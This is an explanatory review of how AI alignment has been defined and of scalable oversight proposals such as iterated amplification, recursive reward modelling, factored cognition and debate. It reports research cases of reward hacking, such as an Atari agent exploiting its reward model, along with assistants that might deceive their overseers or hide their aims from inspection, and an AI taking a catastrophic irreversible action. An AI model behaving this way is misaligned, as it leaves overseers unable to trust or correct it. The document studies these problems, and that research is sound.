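Dai and Christiano also disagreed about what "alignment" should mean. Arbital had defined AI alignment as the whole research topic of building advanced AI that leads to good outcomes when it is run. Dai wanted to keep this broad meaning and call Christiano's problem "AI motivation". Christiano objected that the broad meaning could include almost anything, such as making an AI better at predicting the world. He thought nearly everyone who used the word was in practice talking about pointing an AI in the right direction, and suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad topic.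 A defender of the broad meaning later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that their side seemed to have lost the argument.

### Whether good intentions are enough

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought the definition was too vague, and too weak even where it was clear. She asked about an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning with bad assumptions about people and infers an entirely wrong reward function. Shah thought this AI wasn't aligned, though it might seem so because it is trying to do what its user wants and is only mistaken about what that is. He found this example fuzzy, but expected that in most cases it would be fairly clear whether an AI was aligned, once one knew all the facts.

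This example is awkward for the definition because it describes the kind of value learner the field was trying to move away from. If an AI with a badly wrong model of its user is misaligned, then some mistakes about what people want are failures of motivation, and whether a mistake is a failure of motivation or of competence depends on how bad it is.

Dai found a similar difficulty in systems made of several parts. In one example, an AI that imitates a helpful person can put questions to a powerful question-answering machine. The imitation tries to help, but asks a question that leads the machine to work on something harmful. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. Dai concluded that a system can be aligned in one situation and misaligned in another. Shah thought this particular combination had no single motivation.

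Kosoy's most extreme example was an AI, Alpha, that wants to help its user. A hostile superintelligence called Beta runs many simulations of Alpha's situation, and Alpha concludes that it is probably inside one. The simulated user would approve of some drastic, irreversible action, so Alpha takes it. But Alpha is in the real world, and the action is catastrophic. Shah answered that if Alpha could predict that its real user would object, it wasn't corrigible and was hardly aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because it had the wrong idea of which world it was in. She added that good intentions aren't enough if safety also depends on corrigibility.

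Shah thought this scenario was much less likely than an AI that wants the wrong thing, and he used an analogy to defend working on the likelier problem. In it, someone who can't see the coins has to say whether 21 flips produced more heads than tails. They can easily build a machine that misreports each flip 1 per cent of the time, or they can try to build a perfect machine, with only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. The first machine would give them the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. If they relied on the second, they would be right about 75 per cent of the time, because they would have to guess when it wasn't ready. Shah didn't claim that the numbers matched the real problem.

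Kosoy wanted researchers to write down realistic assumptions about the world and then prove that an AI's regret would stay small if those assumptions held. Shah said that the guarantee would then depend mostly on her assumptions. A designer might prove that a bridge could withstand wind and traffic, and the bridge could still collapse because the designer hadn't thought of resonance. Kosoy replied that nobody has to think of resonance, because it follows from the equations of motion. A good theory can therefore reveal dangers its authors didn't have in mind. She thought this was especially important for superintelligent AI, where learning by trial and error would do too much harm.

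Kosoy and Shah didn't settle their disagreement, which is partly about how much mathematics can prove about the real world. Kosoy's stronger point, which Christiano had already made, is that good intentions don't guarantee safety. Shah replied that most of the danger comes from AI systems with bad intentions, a judgement about probabilities that neither of them could test.

### Which wants, and whose

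Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that a person's intentions are only one of several things an AI could follow. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells his household AI to order cigarettes. The AI could do different things depending on which of Gabriel's six targets its makers had chosen:

| What the AI follows | What it might do |
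|---|---|
| Instructions | Order cigarettes of any kind, in any quantity |
| Expressed intentions | Order one packet of his usual brand |
| Revealed preferences | Order a packet every Friday, because he usually buys one then |
| Informed preferences | Order nicotine patches, if he would choose them with a clear head |
| Interests or well-being | Do whatever is best for him, even if he would disagree |
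| Values | Do what is morally right, including for his children, who breathe the smoke |

Following intentions is safer than following instructions literally, but people can intend to do harm. People also disagree about which morality is true, so Gabriel thought AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than choose one morality as the true one.

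Christiano could answer that choosing an AI's goal is a separate problem from getting the AI to pursue it. His idealised "wants" are also closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to plain intentions. But Gabriel doubted that the two problems can be fully separated, because a training method may suit some moral theories better than others. For example, reinforcement learning fits more easily with theories on which people should maximise good outcomes than with theories based on rights and duties.

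A later paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), questions whether preferences can represent human values at all. A woman choosing between a job abroad and caring for her father may not think either option is better, or that they are equally good. A utility function must give each option a number, so it can't represent values that people are unable to compare.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger objected to the idea of a single operator. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), they sorted situations by whether there are one or many people, and one or many AI systems. Christiano's definition best fits one person with one AI. They argued that this situation wouldn't last long, because once one person can safely hand work to a powerful AI, other people will want to share control of it or build their own. Even if ten fishing companies each had an AI that did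 exactly what its owner wanted, together they could still empty the sea of fish.

The definition could treat a group as the operator, but then someone has to say what the group wants. Christiano gave a partial reply when he spoke to Filan. He expected AI to speed up history so much that later disasters, such as a nuclear war, might look like AI risks. He saw these as problems for a future civilisation run largely by AI systems, and thought people would get through the transition only if some of those systems acted in their interests. On this view, the fishing companies' AI systems could help them negotiate a quota. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to work on such problems directly, because well-meaning AI systems might not solve them in time.

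### How the label "intent alignment" spread

Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment* in *Current Work in AI Alignment*, a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference. He presented the problem of making AI go well as a tree, with the top level separating intent alignment from making AI competent and from coping with its effects on society. He counted understanding people better as a form of competence, as he had in 2018.

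Christiano placed the *alignment tax* further down the tree. This is the extra cost of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. For example, if a safe coding assistant takes twice as long to train as an unsafe one, a company has a reason to release the unsafe one. People can persuade companies to accept the tax, or researchers can try to reduce it. Christiano divided the technical work on reducing it into *outer alignment*, finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour, and *inner alignment*, making sure that the trained system pursues that objective.

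Suppose a company trains a robot to clean kitchens. Outer alignment could fail if the company rewards the robot whenever a camera detects no dirt, because the best strategy may be to hide the dirt in a cupboard. Inner alignment could fail even if the company rewards real cleanliness. If the robot is trained only in kitchens with bare floors, it might learn to aim for bare floors and throw away the rug in a customer's home.

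Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who had introduced the terms inner and outer alignment with colleagues in 2019, tried to relate all these terms in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An AI is *impact aligned* if it doesn't do things people would judge to be bad or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if the best possible way of pursuing its *behavioural objective*, the goal it appears to have from what it does, would be impact aligned. A training objective is outer aligned if every model that does as well as possible on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. A model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own is inner aligned if the best way of pursuing that goal would be acceptable by the standard of the training objective.

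This gave "trying" a more definite meaning but also changed the definition of alignment. Christiano had asked whether an AI was trying to do what one operator wanted, while Hubinger asked whether its apparent goal would lead to outcomes that people in general could accept. Hubinger and his colleagues had described the behavioural objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from an AI's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function, so this definition also needs assumptions about how the AI turns its goals into actions.

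### Use and dispute in 2025 and 2026

Writers on the forums still refer to Christiano's definition. Posts that link to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* include one from December 2025 on formal guarantees of corrigibility and one from August 2026 that proposes tests for the OpenAI model that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A link doesn't show that a writer agrees with the definition, and one post from July 2026 claims in its title to describe an aligned system that killed hundreds of people.

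Some people now use "intent alignment" more narrowly. In a reply to a post called *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a researcher whose work the post cites concedes that the term makes little sense over long timescales, because people have few long-term intentions. The researcher uses it to mean following one person's instructions as that person intended them. This avoids saying what someone would want after long reflection, but it also gives up the appeal to idealised wants that Christiano used to answer Dai.

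Other definitions don't mention the operator's wants. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved if people can build superintelligent AI and get its main benefits without an AI takeover. The essay calls this definition "somewhat deviant" because it doesn't assume that the AI is aligned in the usual sense. Philosophers often keep the older language of values. According to Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, the standard meaning of "value alignment" is making AI systems pursue goals or encode values that in some sense match human values and interests.

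A 2026 paper, *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describes three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers want a future superintelligence to have goals that don't lead to a takeover. Others want AI products to meet society's moral standards. A third group wants an AI's measurable behaviour on a task to match what its developer intended. Christiano's definition overlaps with the first and third, since he was worried about powerful AI taking control but defined the solution by what an operator wants. The difference matters when someone claims to have aligned a model, because a coding assistant can do what its developer intended on every test without this by itself showing what it is trying to do.

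## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Training an AI to try to help its operator requires someone who can tell good work from bad. A hospital manager can see whether an AI ordered enough bandages, but she can't easily judge its thirty-year plan for the region's hospitals. If she rewards the plans that look best to her, the AI may only learn to write plans that look good. Christiano's definition doesn't solve this problem, because an operator who can't judge the work can't train an AI to do it well, or tell from the work whether the AI is trying to help.

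The OpenAI paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by who or what can provide the training signal. A simple program can determine who won a game of Go. A person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But no program or unaided person can reliably judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, because there is too much to consider and the results take years to appear. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

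When developers can't judge whether an AI has done what they actually want, they often reward something they can measure instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. An AI that maximises satisfaction ratings may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high scores. This is much the same failure as in Soares's example of the mechanical dolls, except that the developers never meant the ratings to be a full account of what people value.

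### How iterated amplification works

When people can't answer a question directly, they often split it into smaller ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. One could ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If six million people each eat one pineapple a year, and a pineapple spends a week in storage, about 115,000 are in the country at any time.

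*Iterated amplification* turns this habit into a training method. It needs a human expert, H, and a model, X, which is the AI in training:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict H's final answer from the original question alone, without going through the smaller ones.
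5. H starts again with the improved X as an assistant.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the team of H and the copies of X. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy the easy answers that H can give without help. H can then use those easy answers to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. As this repeats, the team remains slightly more capable than X, and X keeps improving by learning from the team's answers.

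Suppose H always asks five smaller questions and X imitates the team perfectly. The table shows how many questions people would have to answer to do the same work without AI.

| Round | Who answers the original question | Questions at the bottom | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | H alone | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | H, with a model that imitates H alone | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | H, with a model that imitates the round 1 team | 25 | 31 |
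| 3 | H, with a model that imitates the round 2 team | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | H, with a model that imitates the round 3 team | 625 | 781 |

Splitting each question into five smaller ones, four levels deep, gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 questions at the bottom and 781 in total, including the original. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the whole job would take about 130 hours. In round 4, H still asks only five questions, because each model has already learned to do the work of the levels below. A model that learns to imitate the round 4 team can then answer the original question on its own.

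In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran these steps continuously instead of in separate rounds. They also trained a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and used it to generate most of the training data. This saves H's time, since learning to split and combine should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task.

The method resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero improves on its first guess at a move by searching ahead, then learns to predict the result of the search. But AlphaZero has an external standard, because the rules of the game determine who wins, while amplification's only standard is the way H splits questions and combines answers. For example, someone comparing two transit systems has to weigh shorter journeys for commuters against noisier streets for residents. X is supposed to learn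 these value judgements along with the facts.

Amplification therefore doesn't require anyone to infer a utility function. Christiano and colleagues mention inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative but object, much as Armstrong and Mindermann had, that it would need a model of human thinking that observation can't provide. Amplification avoids this by using H's decisions as they are, so it also copies H's mistakes. If H never thinks to ask how a transit system serves disabled passengers, none of the copies will ask either, unless another question leads them to it.

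### The toy experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. One is like following a card through repeated shuffles. The model sees a fixed way of rearranging 64 cards and has to say where a given card will be after, for example, 40 shuffles. It can split this by finding where the card is after 20 shuffles, then where a card starting from that place would be after 20 more. The other problems were to:

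- find the value of a variable defined by a long chain of other variables
- add up a function over every input that fits a pattern
- find the shortest route between two points in a network
- find a label shared by all the points in one part of a network.

A hand-written program played the part of the human and did all the splitting. It could also look up basic facts, such as where one shuffle sends a card. The problems started at size 8 and grew to 64, increasing whenever the model predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers correctly.

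The baseline was a model trained on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems without seeing those answers, and was at worst modestly slower. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed much less supervision. The baseline took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 times, for the chain of variables, and 24,000 times, for the shortest route.

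These results show that the cycle can work. The model learned from slightly improved versions of its own answers without drifting into nonsense, which could easily have happened. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not evidence that people can split up real problems, because they chose problems that a short program could split.

The experiments also hint at how errors build up. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions a level below, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right at once. The loss was small here, but it could be large in a bigger tree. If one wrong answer anywhere spoiled the result, and each of the 781 answers had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the final answer would be right only about 46 per cent of the time. With many real questions, one wrong answer need not spoil the result. A person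 estimating the cost of a railway, for example, can notice that a figure is absurd and ask again.

Christiano and colleagues expected the method to work on real problems mainly because a team of copies of X needs to do only slightly better than one copy. If ten copies do only 10 per cent better, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Human organisations often do better than individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and a team of copies should avoid these problems because each copy is trained only to answer the question it gets.

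### What amplification needs in order to be safe

Much of the safety argument depends on that last point. If H wants to help and every copy of X is trying to help H, the team is probably trying to help, and a model that learns to act like the team may be as well. The same reasoning then applies to the next round. The starting point is safe because H works without useful assistance in the first round.

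The argument therefore depends on intent alignment at every round, as well as better human judgement. Suppose one copy of X favours a railway company and slightly understates the cost of that company's design. H is using X because she can't work out the cost herself, so she may use the false figure in her answer, and the next X will learn from it.

Training X to imitate a helpful team doesn't guarantee that X is trying to help. Christiano had warned against assuming that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which, as a safeguard, the human and the current model also inspect that model during training, each time the team it is imitating changes. The weakness is that the model helps to inspect itself, so if it already has aims of its own, the human can't fully rely on its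 help to find them.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind published a related scheme in November 2018, a month after the amplification paper. It addresses what they call the *agent alignment problem*, which is how to build agents that behave as their users intend. Christiano's problem is similar, but he defines it by what the AI is trying to do rather than how it behaves. Leike and his colleagues consider only one agent with one user, and leave aside whose preferences an AI should serve. They also want the agent to learn only what the user intends for the task at hand, which makes this a kind of narrow value learning.

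Their starting point is ordinary *reward modelling*, in which an agent learns to get high scores from a reward model trained on a user's judgements. A diner can tell good soup from bad without being able to cook, so a user might train an agent to do things that she couldn't do or demonstrate. Leike and colleagues say this rests on two assumptions:

- A model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough.
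- For many tasks people care about, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

They defend the first assumption by noting that most people learn what others intend. Machine learning has also done well with vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. They accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result that inferring a person's reward function from behaviour is impossible in full generality, but reward modelling lets users communicate more directly. Someone can say that she wants coffee at eight every morning, which is easier than making it herself for several days while a machine watches. The machine's designers still have to assume that what she says is a good guide to what she wants. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was unavoidable.

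For the second assumption, Leike and colleagues draw on a well-known type of problem in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. The assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a "yes" may take as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are usually easier to check than to produce. This helps only if people can recognise a bad explanation, and Dai had worried that AI systems might produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

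*Recursive reward modelling* trains AI assistants to help users judge work that is too technical or too long to judge alone. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. The user can't read thousands of draft novels, so she first trains assistants to do simpler jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. She then uses their reports to judge the novels. In general, agent A<sub>1</sub> learns from the user's own judgements, and each later agent A<sub>k</sub> learns from a user who has help from A<sub>k−1</sub>.

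They compare this to a company in which managers assess the people below them, other teams help with the assessments, and so on up to the chief executive. The user can step in at any level. As the company grows, she does a smaller share of the assessment and depends more on the other staff.

The user also has to think of everything that matters. If she leaves out one aspect of the work, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction, which is Russell's problem of the unconstrained variables again. For example, if the assistants check the plot, the grammar and the characters, but no one checks for copying, the agent may learn to take its best scenes from other novels. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list the things to check and another criticise the list for omissions.

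### How the two schemes are related

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification. The user and her assistants form the stronger team, and the new agent learns by trying to earn their approval, whereas X in the amplification experiments learned by copying the team's answers. This difference was already small, since Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important uses the team would give X a reward instead of an answer to copy.

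A perfect copy, however, can be no better than the team it learned from, while an agent trained to earn approval can find solutions that nobody on the team would have thought of. One example of such a solution is the 37th move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in a game of Go. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning could make a system easier to understand and trust, but that such a system might not be able to compete economically.

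The freedom to find new solutions also lets an agent find gaps in its reward model. In an earlier Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. In other tests, reward models matched the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and badly in others, such as Breakout. Leike and colleagues call this kind of failure "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". The danger is smaller if users keep giving feedback while the agent learns, because they can correct the reward model as the agent finds new ways to exploit it.

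To be safe, recursive reward modelling mainly needs better human judgement. Leike and colleagues define alignment by behaviour, so they don't have to show what an agent is trying to do. They argue by induction. The user can train a first agent that behaves well, and if a user with a well-behaved assistant can always train another, every agent in the series will behave well. They say this works only if errors don't grow from one agent to the next, and they leave open whether that is true.

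But the assistants improve the judgement only if their help is honest. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists effective oversight and the ability to check that the agent is still *myopic* as conditions for the scheme. A myopic agent pursues only its reward for the present step, so a myopic assistant has no reason to praise a bad novel today in order to get something else tomorrow. An assistant that plans further ahead might have such a reason, and a user who judges only its reports could miss it. The scheme therefore depends on the assistants being intent-aligned, even though the definition of the problem doesn't mention intent alignment.

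### Factored cognition and Ought's experiments

Both schemes depend on dividing work into parts. In amplification, the team must combine separate pieces of reasoning into an answer, while in recursive reward modelling, the user must judge an outcome from separate reports about it. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people or AI systems can do hard tasks by splitting the reasoning into many small, separate pieces, each done by a person or system that sees little of the whole task.

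Ought, a nonprofit research group, tested whether groups of people can do good work in small pieces. If they can't, there is less reason to expect it from models that imitate people. Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, said its first experiments were small and used people who already knew the research behind them. He planned to then run longer experiments with paid contractors.

Ought (2020) reported on one such experiment, which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims, each backed by short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other participants then each judged a single step without seeing the review or the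 rest of the argument. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

There were 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and participants made 2,722 judgements. When they saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 38, of which 14 were true. It was right 69 per cent of the time and rarely accepted a false claim.

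This result is weaker than it looks. Ought chose the settings, including how high the judges' estimates had to be for a step to pass, after seeing the data. With settings chosen in the same way, judgements of the bare claims were right 55 per cent of the time. Under another reasonable choice of settings, the accuracy of the two-level arguments fell to 55 per cent, and calling every claim false would have scored 51 per cent. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle and said the results didn't show whether two levels worked better than one.

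The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across the review, and the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Other arguments failed because the reviewer never stated the point directly. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film experimental, and no single sentence would convey this.

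Ought thought that bigger arguments and more kinds of evidence would help. Evans (2020) announced the findings on the Alignment Forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai later commented there that the findings didn't seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, since he could find no more reports.

In another of Ought's experiments, *Solving math problems by relay* (July 2020), groups of people worked on mathematics problems without any one person having the full context. According to a comment on the post, the groups did not find this easy, and no one could tell whether the cause was the problems, the people or the software. The commenter concluded that there wasn't much to learn from the experiment about the larger question. Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant it described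 as an application of factored cognition.

### Insights that may not divide

Critics of factored cognition suspect that some thinking can't be done in pieces. Suppose a mathematician is stuck on a problem about knots and sees that it resembles one she solved about the flow of heat. To notice this, she has to have both problems in mind. If ten people each study one part of the knot problem, perhaps none of them will see the resemblance, and there is no obvious smaller question that would have led to it. Leike and colleagues raised a similar difficulty about imitating people. A crucial insight may come from an analogy with a different field, and people's actions may show little of how they found it.

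Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. X never has to reproduce the team's smaller questions, so it doesn't have to work the way the team does. It may learn to solve a problem as a whole and reach the same answer faster. Christiano and colleagues also point out that splitting up a problem only has to help a little. But if a team working in pieces never finds the connection between knots and heat, X has no example of it to learn from, and its training doesn't reward it for finding the connection by itself.

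This objection applies less to recursive reward modelling, because the agent can work by any method, as long as the user and her assistants can recognise a good result. A proof that took a sudden insight to find may still be easy to check line by line. The film review experiment suggests a limit, though, because participants only had to check arguments and still went wrong when the evidence was spread over a whole text.

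### Summarising whole books

Three years after the two papers, OpenAI tried a combined version on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to summarise whole novels. Christiano and Leike, who had by then moved to OpenAI, managed the team.

The books were over 100,000 words long on average, and GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once. A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten or so summaries, and so on until one was left. At every level, people wrote some example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train the summariser.

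Judging in this way takes much less time than judging whole books. A person took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as a single small task. In the same human time, the team could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books, instead of about 100,000 smaller examples and comparisons.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15 per cent got a 5, scores that the human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. The best model trained with rewards was clearly better than one trained only to imitate the example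 summaries.

Some of the errors came directly from cutting up the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through dozens of details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The final summary may therefore omit a main theme of the book. They conclude that splitting up tasks "could be fundamentally limiting", and that nobody yet knows which tasks allow it.

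The people judging the higher levels could not catch such errors, because they compared each summary only with the shorter summaries it was based on. A summary that faithfully repeated the false proposal would have earned a good score. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people look things up in the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid. That approach is closer to recursive reward modelling as Leike and colleagues had described it. They chose the simpler method because GPT-3 was limited in what it could read and because the method was easier to run.

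Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels, and further training on all levels made the largest model worse. The team had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They found that people agreed less about which summary was better when they worked from less coherent summaries. This suggests that poor assistance at one level can weaken the human judgement used to train the next, which bears on the question about growing errors that Leike and colleagues had left open.

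The study still shows that people can give useful feedback on work they have not read in full. It is a limited test of factored cognition, because the program cut up the books in a fixed way and no person or model had to decide how to divide the task. The team also did not train a model to summarise a whole book directly, which would have completed the amplification cycle. The scheme relied on better human judgement, not on any claim about what the summariser was trying to do. People could partly check the summariser's work by tracing a surprising claim in a summary back to the passage it came from.

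### Letting an AI divide the task

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) objects that iterated amplification relies on people to divide tasks, which they can't easily keep doing as the tasks become more complex. It proposes training a more capable AI to break a task into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. The paper also says that recursive reward modelling removes people from the process after the first round, but in Leike and colleagues' description, the user keeps giving feedback while doing a smaller and smaller share of the work.

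If the proposal works, people's ability to divide a problem would no longer be a limit, but the AI that does the dividing would have a great deal of influence. In the hospital example, an AI might divide the thirty-year plan into parts on buildings, staff and costs, each of which looks fine by itself, and leave out how far patients would have to travel. Judging each part better wouldn't reveal the omission. The people relying on the plan would need a way to judge the division itself, or good reason to believe that the AI was trying to help when it divided the plan.

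## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

One way to catch an omission like the one in the hospital plan is to train a second AI and reward it for finding the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018), a month after Christiano published his definition of alignment. All three worked at OpenAI, and they came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

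### How a debate works

*Debate* is a game between two AI systems before a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to attack the other's weak points.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because Bali was enough to defeat her first suggestion.

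The judge hears nothing about beaches, jet lag or Alaskan summers. But if Alice is a strong debater, she will have used her best objection, and its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a beginner can't tell whether an expert's opening move is good but can count the score after two experts finish the game.

The AI learns by *self-play*, as AlphaZero did, with one model playing both sides over many games. To save time, a reward model trained on human verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, the AI can give its opening answer without a debate, since it has learned to open with answers it can defend.

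Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and an AI that aims only to win will tell the truth. The debaters don't have to be trying to help anyone, whereas amplification needs helpful assistants. Debate therefore depends less on the AI's motives than Christiano's definition does, but it requires more of the judge.

### What the complexity result shows

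Irving and colleagues supported their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They also assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

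| What the judge gets | Problems the judge can settle | What these include |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P | Problems the judge can solve without help |
| One AI's answer and argument | NP | Problems whose solutions the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku |
| A debate that can be longer for longer questions | PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns |

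Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that one too. Because the total being split is wrong, at least one half is always wrong. After about seven splits they are arguing over a single number, and Alice has to claim, for example, that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. For all numbers of up to 30 digits, about 100 splits would be enough.

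In principle, then, a judge can supervise far more capable debaters without following most of their reasoning. The result doesn't show that people can do this. The theorem allows a different judge for each problem and assumes that each judge applies its rules perfectly, whereas a person may get tired or prefer the more fluent speaker. It also assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, which may require him to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues said that these were only analogies and that experiments would have to show whether debate works with people.

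### Following one path instead of the whole tree

Amplification can also solve problems in PSPACE under similar assumptions. With amplification, the human's answer depends on the whole tree of smaller questions, while a debate follows only the branch on which the debaters disagree. For example, if a person can compare only two destinations at a time, amplification needs about ten levels of comparisons to find the best of 1,000. In a debate, Alice names one destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

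Debate also relies on the debaters, rather than the human, to think of questions. Amplification can miss a question that the human doesn't think to ask, but a debater has a reason to raise it if doing so could win the debate.

The disadvantage is that some conclusions don't depend on any one branch. A doctor may diagnose an illness from ten mild symptoms, none of which means much alone. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They were not sure this would give the right answer when the evidence combines in complicated ways.

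### Debates about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the whole picture. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels from the pen strokes. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

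| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy when the liar could change its claim | Accuracy when the liar had to commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each picture and won if any of them worked, but the honest debater still usually won. The gap between the last two columns shows how much easier lying is for a debater that can change its answer during the debate.

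The experiment tested the judge more than the training. The debaters searched for the best pixels with full access to the judge instead of learning to debate, so the experiment can't show whether self-play would lead to honesty. Unlike sentences, the pixels they revealed also couldn't be false. Most of the successful lies made a digit look like an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels inside the strokes, so an honest debater had no way to show that a stroke was missing.

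### Replacing the debaters with people

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers could test debate without waiting for better language models. People could play the debaters as well as the judge, which would make the test a psychology experiment. In an accompanying notice, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it was hiring social scientists to do this work full time.

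The main uncertainty was how well people could judge debates. Someone who already believes a false statement may reject the premises of any argument against it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct mistakes if the judge was above some threshold of ability, but that below it the debaters would learn to exploit and worsen the judge's biases. In *Safety at OpenAI*, a talk that April, Irving (2019) called the threshold mostly an educated guess, which Christiano shared, and said people seemed to be close to it. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether training, careful selection or teams of judges could raise people further above it.

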